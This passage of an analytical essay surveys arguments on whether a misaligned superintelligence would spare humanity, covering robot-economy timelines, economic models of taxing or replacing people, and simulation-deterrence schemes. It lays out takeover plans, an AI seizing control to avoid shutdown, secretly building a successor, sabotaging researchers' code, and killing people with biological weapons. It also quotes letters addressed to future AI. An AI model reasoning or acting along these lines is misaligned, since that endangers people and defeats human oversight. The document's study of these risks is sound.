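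The second and third requirements may also make the fourth easier to meet. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had gained lasting control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years. It could get some people to make weapons under a false pretext, or order part of the population to kill the rest. Cotra agrees that AIs could perhaps take over and keep control while people still did important physical work for them. An AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last human, but it could get there long after the takeover.

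*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes one way an AI could stop needing humans. The AI takes over a single country while hiding behind human leaders, and spends about a year having robots build more robots. Then it attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. According to the post, though, other countries might notice the robot economy and bomb it before it was finished. A year also looks very short compared with Denain and Rivière's estimates, even for a superintelligence.

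### Waiting for the robot economy

Even an AI that could survive without people might be worse off without them. A later issue of Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry. At adequacy, machines could just barely keep production going without humans, though output would collapse. At parity, losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the humans. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left, because they only get in the way. An AI that had only reached adequacy in making chips and power might lose most of its output by killing everyone.

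Losing that output would matter little to a patient AI in the long run. Suppose killing everyone cut its output by 90 percent, and what remained doubled every year. Its output would recover in about 3.3 years. At the rate the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach, that delay would reduce its eventual resources by about one part in 1.7 billion. The loss would matter much more to an AI that was impatient, had a rival, or feared that survivors would attack while it was weak. Such an AI would have reason to wait until it had more robots.

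*AI 2027* describes such a wait. In its scenario, a superintelligence called Agent-5 persuades the American government in 2028 to set up special economic zones, where it plans factories and people build them. It instructs the workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Cotra's earpiece example. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month.

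That is 12 million a year, several times what Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach two years later. They assume human managers, while the scenario has a superintelligence in charge. This could explain some of the gap, but the scenario's pace still looks very fast. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one of the people behind the scenario expected that by about the middle of 2028, AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI ones. That was earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029, but still later than in the scenario.

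The robot economy in *AI 2027* would take about a year to double on its own. It grows faster because it trades with the human economy, which sends it supplies and has plenty of old equipment to take apart. An early attack on humans would therefore slow the AI down, even if it could survive without them. Trade becomes less useful as the robots learn to make more for themselves and start to need things that people can't supply.

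In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which promises to serve everyone and has no rival. It could overpower humanity at once, but it waits because it cares a great deal about succeeding and each month of growth improves its chances. Meanwhile it cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more each week that it doesn't betray them.

That part of the story is quite believable even if the dates are wrong. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. A cautious AI might also be unsure, which would give it another reason to wait.

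In the scenario, Consensus-1 builds around the remaining humans for about three months, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. When the robots run out of room, it decides that the humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons. By then, people have almost nothing left to sell to the robots except old equipment for scrap.

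## Economic models in which a misaligned AI leaves humans alive

Even an AI that could survive alone would lose people's future output by killing or robbing them. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has built a series of simple models around this idea. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that the AI is stronger than humanity, wants resources and gives human welfare no weight, but still finds that it often does best by leaving people alive and productive.

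Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed an earlier version of Thompson's paper, which is mostly about how doom might not happen. The blog had promised to share any serious model of AI doom and complained that the people who predict doom weren't supplying any.

### Buying, stealing and skimming

In the simplest model, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can put up with the theft, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

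Suppose the AI gains 5 by buying the zinc, gains 100 by stealing it unpunished, and loses 50 if it steals and is punished. It will buy if it expects punishment. But people will punish it only if they lose less that way than by accepting the theft. If they would lose 80 by accepting the theft and 30 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will punish it. If they would lose 150 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, and an AI that can work this out will steal.

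A superintelligence could probably evade any punishment, so Thompson drops that option. He supposes instead that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and that people can move between territories. If the local AI takes everything, people move permanently to a rival's territory. The AI can instead skim, taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each year after people have fled, and *T* what it gets every year from skimming. The discount factor δ is the value the AI puts today on one unit of zinc that will arrive next year. It is close to 1 for a patient AI and close to 0 for an impatient one. The AI skims if

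δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, skimming gives up 60 this year and gains 30 in every later year. The condition then holds whenever δ is at least 2/3. The AI would therefore still choose skimming at a discount rate as high as 50 percent a year, which would be extremely impatient for a human investor.

People can take their tools and skills to another territory but not the zinc in the ground, so their leaving hurts the AI only if it needs them to mine it. They also need somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival might steal less because it has little use for zinc or is kinder, but the model doesn't guarantee that such a rival exists.

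### Olson's bandits

People may have nowhere to flee if the AIs collude or one is far stronger than the rest. Thompson thinks humanity would probably avoid catastrophe even then, based on an argument from the economist Mancur Olson.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, recalls finding the idea by chance while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Like other warlords, Feng taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continually and the bandits robbed them only when passing through.

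A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. His victims soon stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will be back next year, so he wants people to keep working and takes only a regular share as tax.

Suppose people would produce 100 a year if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. A 20 percent tax brings in 16 (20 percent of 80), a 50 percent tax brings in 25, and an 80 percent tax brings in only 16, because people produce just 20. So even a ruler who cares only about revenue will tax no more than 50 percent. At that rate he also gets half of any increase in output, so he will build a road if it adds more than twice its cost to what people produce. Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" in the country.

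Thompson's dominant AI is in the same position as the settled bandit. It taxes people instead of taking everything they have if the same condition holds, but *s* is now what it can take from people who have lost their tools or their reason to work. Thompson concludes that even an AI that enslaved everyone would provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough to cover their cost.

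Olson adds that a ruler who expects to last only a year does best to seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Subjects therefore had good reason to want their king to live long. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. These traits remove one cause of impatience, but an immortal agent could still care very little about the distant future.

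Real dictators don't always follow this logic. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both presided over famines that killed millions of the people they were taxing. An AI that wanted only zinc would presumably follow Olson's logic more closely than they did, but one that feared its subjects more than it valued their output might not treat them much better.

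### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest model, the AI also has no long-term stake. It deals with people only once, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. He bases the model on the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

The AI will take whatever people store, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can steal the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Suppose stealing is worth 1, doing something else is worth 4, and the zinc is worth 5 on delivery. The AI has to wait for delivery, so it discounts the 5 by a factor β. It pays in advance if 5β is at least 4, so β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay poor but alive.

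A strike works because the AI can't steal what nobody has made yet. But land, ore and sunlight already exist, and people can't withhold them by stopping work. The AI could also break the strike by forcing people to work instead of paying them.

Thompson thinks the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave its territory, and it is too impatient to care about what they would produce later.

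### When replacing people pays better

In all of these models, the AI's income is assumed to fall once people have fled, stopped working or died. This assumption concerns land and energy as well as labour. People need land and sunlight for homes and food, and the AI could use both for machines instead. If the machines produced more than the AI could take from people, *s* would be larger than *T*. The condition δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* would then fail for every value of δ below 1, so people would not be protected however patient the AI was.

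Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. A rancher keeps cattle only while they are the best use of his pasture. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that several startups are trying to make beef without cows because cows take up so much farmland.

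Replacing people would probably require a large investment. Suppose the AI can take 40 a year from the humans on a piece of land. It could instead pay 25,000 once to clear the land and install machines that yield 1,000 a year. An income of *x* a year forever is worth *x*/*r* today, where *r* is the AI's discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value of keeping the humans | Value of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
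| 10% | 400 | −15,000 |
| 5% | 800 | −5,000 |
| 3.84% | 1,042 | 1,042 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 25,000 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the AI keeps the humans because the machines that would replace them don't pay for themselves, but at 2 percent it replaces them. A lower discount rate means the AI is more patient, which stops it from robbing people but also makes it willing to invest in replacing them.

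With the earlier figures, the two calculations together imply that people are safe only if the AI's discount rate is between 3.84 and 50 percent. Above that range, the AI steals everything at once, and below it, the AI replaces people with machines. The range shrinks as machines get cheaper. If they cost 5,000, the AI replaces people at any rate below about 19 percent. If they cost less than about 1,900, people aren't safe at any rate.

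The AI could collect both incomes by putting its machines on an asteroid and continuing to tax the people on Earth. This would protect people for as long as the AI had empty sites that were just as good. But an AI that wanted as much as possible would keep building, and Earth would attract it because it already has mines, roads and refined metal. Eventually the AI would have to choose between the 40 a year it got from humanity and the 1,000 a year it could get from the same ground.

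Patience also affects whether an AI attacks at all. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns 1 in every period, with a 1 percent chance each period that people will shut it down for good. It can remove this risk by seizing control, but it then loses that period's earnings and a further amount *C*.

With a discount factor of 0.99, obeying is worth about 50 to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the extra loss from an attack, so the AI attacks if *C* is less than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is worth 9.2 and seizing control is worth at most 9, so the AI leaves people in charge even if *C* is zero. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that every takeover succeeds, but it shows why short-sighted AIs might be safer.

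Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, because a short-sighted AI with great power would plunder people. Saklakov's model suggests that such an AI would be less likely to seize great power. The two results are compatible because Thompson starts with an AI that is already too strong to resist. Short-sightedness seems to make a takeover less likely but worse for people if it happens, at least until the AI can replace them cheaply.

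### Comparative advantage and horses

Thompson's best answer to the replacement problem, given in a footnote, is that a superintelligence would do better to leave work such as zinc mining to people and tax what they produce. It might mine zinc better than they do, but its processors could be designing nanomachines or working on interstellar engineering instead, while people have less valuable things to do with their time.

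The economist David Ricardo explained the principle of comparative advantage in 1817 with an example about cloth and wine. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 hours for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one unit of each, they end up with the same goods after 200 and 160 hours. Trade therefore saves both countries work, even though Portugal can make both goods in fewer hours than England.

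Both sides do gain from trade, but only compared with not trading at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries can each refuse to trade and live on what they make. A dictator who conquered Portugal would still want an efficient division of labour between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted for them. *Comparative Advantage and AI* adds that the theorem doesn't rule out one trader doing better still by killing the other and taking their goods.

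Even an AI that trades peacefully with humans may pay them too little to live on. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and about 4.5 million in 1959, according to a comment under the post on horses. The number has since risen to about 6.65 million. During the decline, there must still have been useful loads for horses to pull while trucks did other work, but the horses' work no longer paid for their oats and the land needed to grow them.

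A similar calculation could apply to people. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for the price of one kilowatt-hour of electricity, including its share of the cost of the machine. Nobody who can get such a machine will pay the person more than that. A human body uses 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting the energy lost in growing food. Hiring the person would still make sense at a low enough wage, but the person would starve on it. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the same point about the market price of labour, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory does not determine how traders divide the gains.

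Human labour might also be worth less than nothing to a superintelligence if people slowed it down. One commenter imagined a toddler offering to make dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler has plenty of free time, but the parent would have to supervise, clean up and probably cook again.

*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* makes a serious case that human labor would keep some value. It argues that engines could do nearly everything horses did, while people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can use new technology to become more productive. It concedes that this doesn't guarantee good wages. The case also relies partly on people owning the AIs and spending the profits on things other people make. That may be reasonable for an economy that humans control, but humans wouldn't own the AIs after a takeover.

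According to Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid jobs might survive because the supply of AI will be limited. Smith makes an important exception for the case where AI companies could turn energy into more computing power, since it might then be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI. Thompson's answer has the same weakness because it relies on the AI's computing power being scarce, and the AI could build more processors. It could also use simple robots to dig for the zinc, which doesn't require superintelligence.

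Mohseni has a more general model of what trade can do for people. Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people would keep a fraction θ of its output if they stopped cooperating. It will give up at most 1 − θ of its resources for their help. If θ is 95 percent, for example, it will give up at most 5 percent. Trade can leave people as well off as they were before AI only if they need a share smaller than 1 − θ. Making the AI more capable doesn't raise this limit, because it multiplies what the AI can make with people and without them by the same amount.

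As machines take over more of the work, θ approaches 1 and the most the AI will pay approaches zero. Rival AIs may bid against one another for human workers, as Thompson hopes, but this doesn't raise the limit, because none will pay more than the workers add. People might survive on much less than Mohseni's standard requires, but once θ reaches 1, anything the AI leaves them is a loss to it.

People also compete with one another. If ten towns can all supply the zinc, each has a reason to undercut the other nine, until none gets more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni concludes that being needed helps people only if nobody else can supply the same thing. Thompson's strike, in which people refuse to produce until the AI pays, would therefore need nearly everyone to join and stay in.

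Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might want nothing that people make. It would have little reason to steal from them, but pollution from its factories could still do them enormous harm. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. This seems the weakest part of his paper, because people would need to offer something that the AI wanted and couldn't take.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on the income from their property, without working, if humans and AIs accept the same law. But somebody has to enforce that law after people have lost the power to do so. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would be either another AI, which would need its own reason to care about people, or some restraint that engineers had managed to build into the AI itself.

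### Fear of a stronger successor

An AI might also leave people alone because it never became strong enough to rob them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, reaches this conclusion using a model called the jungle, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Gans's paperclip AI starts with no power, and he assumes that it can gain power only by building another AI that specialises in gaining it.

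In one model, an AI that wants to make paperclips could build a helper AI that seeks power. The helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want all available resources for gaining still more power, starting with its maker's. The paperclip AI could make some paperclips without the helper but none with it, so it never switches the helper on. Instead, it gets its metal by trade, which leaves people no worse off than before. It can safely build AIs that only do research, because they have no power to take its resources. Those AIs wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, since it would take their resources too.

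Gans argues that the paperclip AI could not solve this problem by telling the helper to hand over whatever it seizes. Like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, the helper could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep running and gathering power. The paperclip AI would then have the same trouble controlling the helper that people have controlling the paperclip AI.

Gans's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an AI must build a separate specialist to gain power. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, tries to do without that assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He imagines an AI whose trainers rewarded it for making paperclips, and which came to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable version of itself with the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is faster than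 bending them, and comes to value casting. Although the new version is an improvement by the trainers' standards, it is a disaster by the first AI's, because it will use all the metal for casting.

The same could happen if the AI rewrote itself, since the new version might no longer care about bending metal. Even exact copies could threaten the original if each wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, because they would then compete with it.

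Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from building a stronger one depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger in a stronger AI, building one, and making it share its builder's goals. An AI that already had the third ability would have nothing to fear from a stronger AI. But Salib expects AIs to gain the abilities in the order listed, as people seem to be doing. Almost anyone can understand the danger, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

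AI models have shown no sign of this reluctance so far. AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, and the models generally do the work. This doesn't refute Salib, because he warned that humans might push ahead regardless, and because today's models may not have goals stable enough to be worth protecting. But an AI's reluctance would matter little if its makers trained the next model themselves.

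The risk of replacement could drive an AI to build a successor as well as to attack in desperation. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people will replace the AI with a model that doesn't share its goals. If the AI does nothing, its goals have a 20 percent chance of surviving. If it secretly builds a successor that has a 40 percent chance of sharing them, it doubles their chances. An AI that nobody was about to replace would be foolish to do this, because its goals would be more likely to survive if it did nothing.

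Some improvements involve little risk to the AI's goals. Salib accepts that running the same mind on faster hardware would be fairly safe for it, though he thinks that people might notice if it built a chip factory and that a much faster mind might come to want different things. An AI might also learn to check what its successor wanted. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will one day be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by learning to understand and edit their own workings or by designing a more comprehensible kind of AI. Gans agrees that the restraint he describes disappears if an AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goals.

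A superintelligence would probably be better than people at solving this problem, so the fear seems likely to restrain the most dangerous AIs least. It would more plausibly restrain an AI of roughly human ability that understands the danger but can't yet do anything about it. This might give people some extra time, but it wouldn't help if they had already built an AI strong enough to take over without improving itself.

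The fear also gives an AI a reason to act against people, since they are the most likely to build something stronger. Salib suggests that AIs might save humanity from itself by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. But an AI that gave human survival no weight would choose whatever method worked best, which Soares guessed would be killing everyone.

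## An appeal addressed to future AI, and the chance that it is being tested

In March 2023 three academics and a student posted *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) on LessWrong, asking a future superintelligence not to kill everyone. They expected an AI to read it there before gaining the power to destroy humanity. They apologise for any arguments that waste the AI's processing power, and mostly assume that it neither loves nor hates people.

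Turchin (2017) had already written such a letter in *Message to Any Future AI*, telling the AI to trust only versions authorised by Turchin or, after Turchin's death, by an unnamed successor whom the AI could identify for itself. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, later revised the 2023 letter to make its case less centred on humans.

Few of the reasons in the 2023 letter are moral. The letter reminds the AI that people created it, but hardly mentions gratitude. It asks the AI to consider that there may be a universal morality it hasn't discovered yet, which might value living things. It also says that if the AI isn't conscious, its preferences should count for much less than those of people, who are. The letter suggests that the AI may have "dropped a negative sign somewhere" if it believes that it shares human values but still wants to exterminate humanity.

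Most of the letter appeals to the AI's own interests. An AI with a computer the size of a planet will learn a great deal, and might discover a use for people after killing them. Bringing them back could take more resources than keeping them alive. The AI might also be wrong about its own goals. If it hated the sight of some piece of text, it might have deleted that fact from its code so that no enemy could exploit it, and it could have hidden other goals from itself the same way. Somebody might also have planted code that will harm the AI if it attacks.

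Other powerful beings might also care how a superintelligence treats people. Other AIs might trust it more if it respected human property, and the AIs it builds might be less likely to turn on it if it had spared its own makers. A friendly AI might be in hiding, or aliens might be watching, and Miller and colleagues suggest that humans could serve as ambassadors to the aliens. They also offer to keep producing training data, and ask for a few centuries to look for other ways of being useful. Their most hopeful suggestion is that the AI should set the variable that measures its success to infinity and then shut down.

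One commenter replied in the role of an AI that wants only to make tiny squiggles. This AI would keep people while it was unsure whether they could help, but its first priority would be to work out the best strategy. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long", the commenter wrote in that role. This seems right, so the value of keeping options open declines as the AI learns, much as the value of studying people does.

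A longer rebuttal on the same forum went through the letter from the AI's point of view. It accepted that the AI might want to keep some humans in case they proved useful, but argued that a few thousand would be enough, just as people could preserve the three-toed sloth without supporting a billion of them. The AI could house the humans in a space station and turn off the life support if they caused trouble. The rebuttal also argued that people have no right to demand mercy because they treat animals badly. But an indifferent AI wouldn't care what people deserve, so how they treat animals wouldn't matter to it.

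The argument about property has a further weakness. Farmers who slaughter cattle don't find it harder to borrow from a bank, because the bank doesn't judge how they will treat lenders by how they treat cattle. Another AI would likewise want to know how the superintelligence treats beings that can trade or fight back.

Some readers doubted that any letter could help. One compared writing one to arguing with a steel-rolling machine that has already caught your arm. Another saw an outside chance that the letter would work earlier, by becoming part of AI training data. The letter expresses the same hope and invites people to share copies. A letter that influenced training wouldn't have to persuade a superintelligence of anything, but it might teach the wrong lesson. An AI that learned from it to suspect a test might behave well only until it was sure there wasn't one.

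### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

If there is a universal morality, a superintelligence might be better placed than anyone to find it. Many people expect that it would then act on what it found, and so become good whatever its makers had done. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), an essay by the philosopher Tim Mulgan, traces the dispute about this to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Followers of Hume think that learning more about the world can show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Followers of Kant think some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so rational beings who learn enough will end up wanting the same things.

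A reader of the essay objected that Hume did allow knowledge to change some desires. If you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass contains petrol, you stop wanting it. But you wanted that glass only as a means to drinking gin, and you still want gin. A superintelligence would presumably revise its instrumental goals all the time as it learned. The dispute is over whether knowledge alone could change its final goals.

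Mulgan describes how a discovery about the universe might transform what a superintelligence wanted. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal, and a superintelligence would want to understand the universe far better than people do. It might discover a God, or a reason why the universe exists. People can't rule out such a discovery until they understand the universe themselves.

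That is a real possibility, but according to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could learn a moral truth without being moved by it. If it foresaw that a discovery would change its goals, it would have a reason to avoid making it, just as the chess robot has a reason not to let anyone make it enjoy checkers. It might therefore avoid moral philosophy altogether.

Mulgan thinks AIs are more likely to converge on the same values if engineers have designed them to be friendly. To help people reliably, an AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to be in distress, or to have a goal that someone else can thwart. This would make it a rational agent in Kant's sense, whereas an AI that merely made paperclips very efficiently might not be one.

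But the values such AIs converged on might not favour humans. Mulgan imagines superintelligences that discover a God to whom people are irrelevant, and that reluctantly set humanity aside to pursue some higher purpose. In that case, engineers who tried to make AI friendly might leave people worse off than if they hadn't tried.

The letter supposes that a universal morality would value preserving biological life and preventing unnecessary suffering. But if only preventing suffering mattered, the AI might decide that everyone should die painlessly. If only happiness mattered, it might replace people with minds that are better at being happy. So even an AI that discovered and obeyed the true morality would spare people only if that morality required it.

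### The simulation deterrent

An AI with no moral sense might still spare people if it suspected that someone was testing it. Rolf Nelson proposed this in a series of blog posts in late 2007, ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). People can't threaten an AI that is much stronger than they are, but they might persuade it that it could be in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is friendly to them and will reward it for treating them well.

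The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar case in 2004, with a human villain. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base when he receives a message from philosophers on Earth. They say they have made an exact duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded that he should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

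Nelson's version for AI has two engineers, Alice and Bob. Alice can build a friendly AI, while Bob would accidentally build one that cares only about its own reward. They toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. Before the toss, Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's AI inside a simulation and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. Under the promise, her AI would switch the copy off unless the copy treats people decently.

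Suppose Bob's AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world without regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free. In the simulation it gets 0.999 for sparing them and 0 for harming them. If there is an even chance that Alice won the toss, harming people is worth 0.5 on average and sparing them is worth 0.999. The AI does better by sparing people if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is above 0.1 percent. People would then survive even if Bob won and there was no simulation.

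In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of influence anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to the book, lists it as one way to control an AI without changing what it wants.

In general, an AI that wants resources should spare people if the chance of a test multiplied by the reward for passing it is greater than what it gives up by sparing them. Suppose it would give up a billionth of its eventual resources, or 10⁻⁹. If it sees one chance in 10,000 that someone is testing it for mercy, and the reward would be worth a thousandth of its resources, then sparing people is worth

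10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

to it, which is a hundred times what it gives up. It could be nearly certain that nobody was testing it and still have a good reason to spare everyone.

An AI might well take seriously the chance that it is being tested. Miller and colleagues argue that if humanity survives and keeps its present interests, future people may run enormous numbers of simulations of this period, as research or as historical video games. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin suggests that the tests may be nested, so that an AI that had escaped from one simulation couldn't be sure it wasn't in another. Companies also train and test AI in artificial environments throughout its development, and one reader of the rebuttal thought that an AI should assume by default that this was still going on.

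### Testers who want something else

The calculation above leaves out testers who would reward the AI for killing people. If their chance is *q*, the chance of testers who reward mercy is *p*, and both offer a reward of *r*, then an AI that gives up *c* by sparing people should do so only if

(*p* − *q*) × *r* > *c*.

With *r* at 10⁻³ and *c* at 10⁻⁹, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one in a million. If *p* is one in 10,000, the deterrent fails once testers who reward killing are 99 percent as likely as testers who reward mercy. If testers who reward killing are the more likely of the two, the AI has an extra reason to kill.

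Soares thinks people believe in merciful testers mainly because they want things to turn out well. He asks why the simulators wouldn't reward an AI for pursuing its own goals very well, or for filling the universe with some shape they happen to like. He is right that an AI can't work out what to do from the bare possibility that it is in a simulation. The argument also needs some evidence about who would run the simulation and why.

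Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth just before a takeover would think first of Earth's own descendants, who would have an obvious interest in the subject. Some of these descendants might be AIs that had killed everyone, but a surviving humanity would have at least as much reason to run such simulations. Matolcsi publicly promises to pay for some of these simulations if he lives long enough, and hopes that an AI will find the promise and take it as evidence that people elsewhere have made similar ones.

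An AI that listened to imaginary simulators could also be dangerous. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an Oracle, an AI that answers questions, which comes to believe that beings in another universe have simulated it to influence its decisions. When a poor farmer asks why anyone would simulate his whole life in such detail for that purpose, the Oracle replies that he doesn't exist outside the one sentence it has just heard him speak. Anyone could control such an AI by being a more plausible simulator than humanity's descendants.

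### Ten planets for one

Under Matolcsi's plan, people who had built a friendly superintelligence and settled much of the universe would use a small part of their resources to simulate civilisations about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI took over a simulated world, they would watch what it did next.

To pass, the AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and otherwise leave people alone. It also has to change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on.

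An AI in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these tests. If it wants paperclips, sparing Earth means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if it isn't. It can still take the rest of the universe. As it does, it will grow more confident that nobody is simulating it, because simulating a whole universe would take an enormous amount of computation, but by then it will have already made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

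Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed during the takeover. He would give it two planets if it kept only a small free population, or if it ran conscious scans of everyone in a virtual world. He would add another ten if it improved life on Earth in ways that its people didn't mind.

Ten planets may be far too little compensation, because the AI would probably lose more from delay than from giving up Earth. If aliens are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks each year of delay could reduce what the AI ends up with by as much as one part in 100 million. He suggests that enough people would care about saving their families to set aside one part in ten million for such compensation.

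In this proposal, people who survived offer to pay an AI that won somewhere else for sparing the people there, so there must be enough of both survivors and such AIs. Suppose each surviving civilisation sets aside a ten-millionth of its resources, and each victorious AI gives up a billionth of its own by sparing people. One civilisation's fund can then repay a hundred AIs, so the deal is worthwhile for the AIs only if there is at least one surviving civilisation for every hundred that lost.

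Philosophers and decision theorists call such a deal acausal trade, because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Soares and another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that in such a trade only the total reward matters, not the number of simulations. Matolcsi agreed that this would be true of an ideally rational AI. But he thinks the first AI to take over may reason more like people do, and would be more impressed by a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each than by one with a reward of ten million planets, even though the total is the same.

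### Too few survivors

Soares's main objection is that there may be hardly any survivors to reward an AI for sparing people. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches in which chance events turn out differently. A 20 percent chance of survival may only reflect people's uncertainty about whether they are doomed, much as someone who can't do a sum may give an answer a 20 percent chance of being right. It doesn't follow that people survive in 20 percent of the branches from here.

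If 75 coin tosses would all have to go differently for people to survive, they survive in only one branch in about 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that the survivors could use everything they owned to make paperclips and still not buy a single star for the people in the other branches.

He accepted that the number depends on when the branches split. If they split fifty years ago, 75 chance events would be plenty, because different people would have been born. Greenblatt similarly argued that a tiny accident could have prevented Soares from being born. If Soares's work improves humanity's chances by even one in ten billion, survival is far more sensitive to chance than 75 coin tosses would imply.

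Matolcsi and Greenblatt seem to have the stronger argument, at least over decades. But the survivors would then be different people. Soares points out that people who branched off from us recently might care about us as other versions of themselves, but almost all of them are dead too. People who branched off long ago are more likely to have survived, but they have a vast number of lost populations to help and no special reason to choose ours.

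Different AIs will also want different things. Soares imagines one that makes paperclips and another that makes giant gold obelisks, and doubts that survivors could work out what each wanted. Matolcsi replies that survivors could simulate how such AIs come about and see which goals are common. If one in a hundred of these AIs wanted paperclips, the paperclip AIs would receive a hundredth of what the survivors offered, but they would hold only a hundredth of the worlds humanity lost, so the terms would be the same for each AI.

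Survivors might also have to compete with other AIs. An AI that had taken over another branch could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI would turn its last planet into staples. To save people, the survivors would have to offer more than every such rival.

Greenblatt is more hopeful, because he counts aliens among those who might trade for human survival. He guesses that about half of all resources belong to life that evolved. Such creatures would usually dislike being exterminated, and many would give up a moderate amount of resources to save others from it. Even if they held only a thousandth of all resources, he thinks they would have enough to prevent the worst slaughter. This is much of the reason he gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have a motive to keep people alive.

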